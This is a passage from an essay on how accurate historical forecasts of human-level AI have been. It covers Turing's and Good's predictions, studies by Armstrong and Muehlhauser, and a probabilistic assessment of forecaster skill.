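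Armstrong and colleagues explain this partly by the nature of the task. Experts judge well when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but forecasters of human-level AI get almost no such feedback. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish "grind", which takes a predictable amount of work, from insight, which comes unpredictably. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof in 2026 came years before forecasters expected it. Turing's estimate of sixty programmers treated machine intelligence as grind, but it also needed insight.

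For his 2016 study for Coefficient Giving, Luke Muehlhauser read histories of AI and tracked down famous forecasts in their original context. He found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how strong it was. Marvin Minsky denied making the forecast of "three to eight years" that *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970. Muehlhauser also examined 65 forecasts from an edited version of the same database. Only five came from the earliest AI scientists, while 41 came from a close-knit circle of futurists or a single series of interviews. He warned against drawing strong conclusions from such a sample.

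All these studies appeared before any language model had met Turing's figure. No comparable study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have updated the count.

### Judging the forecasters

Turing and Good were both mathematicians with philosophical interests, but two forecasts, especially two famous ones, are poor evidence of whether such people are good judges of the future. If twenty people each had a one-in-ten chance of coming as close as Turing did by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰), and later writers would probably remember that one.

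Optimism, as well as fame, may skew the sample of forecasts. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts on AI, and that optimistic forecasts are more likely to be published. Muehlhauser notes that most early publications on AI gave no dates. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. When Minsky offered at a 1961 panel discussion to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually learn to read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "Will I live so long?"

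In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 per cent expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. The last group, which was the largest, was right, because nobody had built such a machine by 2022.

Shannon and Bar-Hillel were also mathematically trained and interested in philosophical questions, but they disagreed with Turing and Good. Turing and Good had discussed machine intelligence during the war, so their forecasts were not independent. Their two misses are only weak evidence against their skill as forecasters, as a rough calculation in Turing's decibans shows. Suppose a skilled forecaster meets 60 per cent of such deadlines and an unskilled one 20 per cent. A miss is then half as likely from the skilled forecaster, which is about 3 decibans of evidence against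 skill. Two independent misses would make about 6, a factor of four. Because Turing's and Good's misses were not independent, their total is between 3 and 6. Turing's late success is evidence of skill, but its strength depends on how much credit a forecast should get for coming true after 75 years instead of 50.

A defender can reply that Turing deserves credit for making a claim that could be proved wrong. Muehlhauser's later review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, found that long-range forecasts are often too vague to check and rarely come with a stated level of confidence. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, for example, expected people and computers to think in partnership for 15 years before machines could do much alone, then added that the 15 might be "10 or 500". Minsky wrote in 1961 that machines "may" surpass us within our lifetime,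 which, like Licklider's estimate, could not be proved wrong. Turing named a score, a time limit and an approximate date, so experimenters could check his forecast long after his death, and his critics could see in 2000 that it had failed.

Clarity is a good reason to prefer forecasts like Turing's, but it doesn't make them accurate. Simon and Newell's chess forecast was at least as clear, and it was wrong by a factor of four. Good's forecast was less clear than Turing's because he offered no test for his machine.
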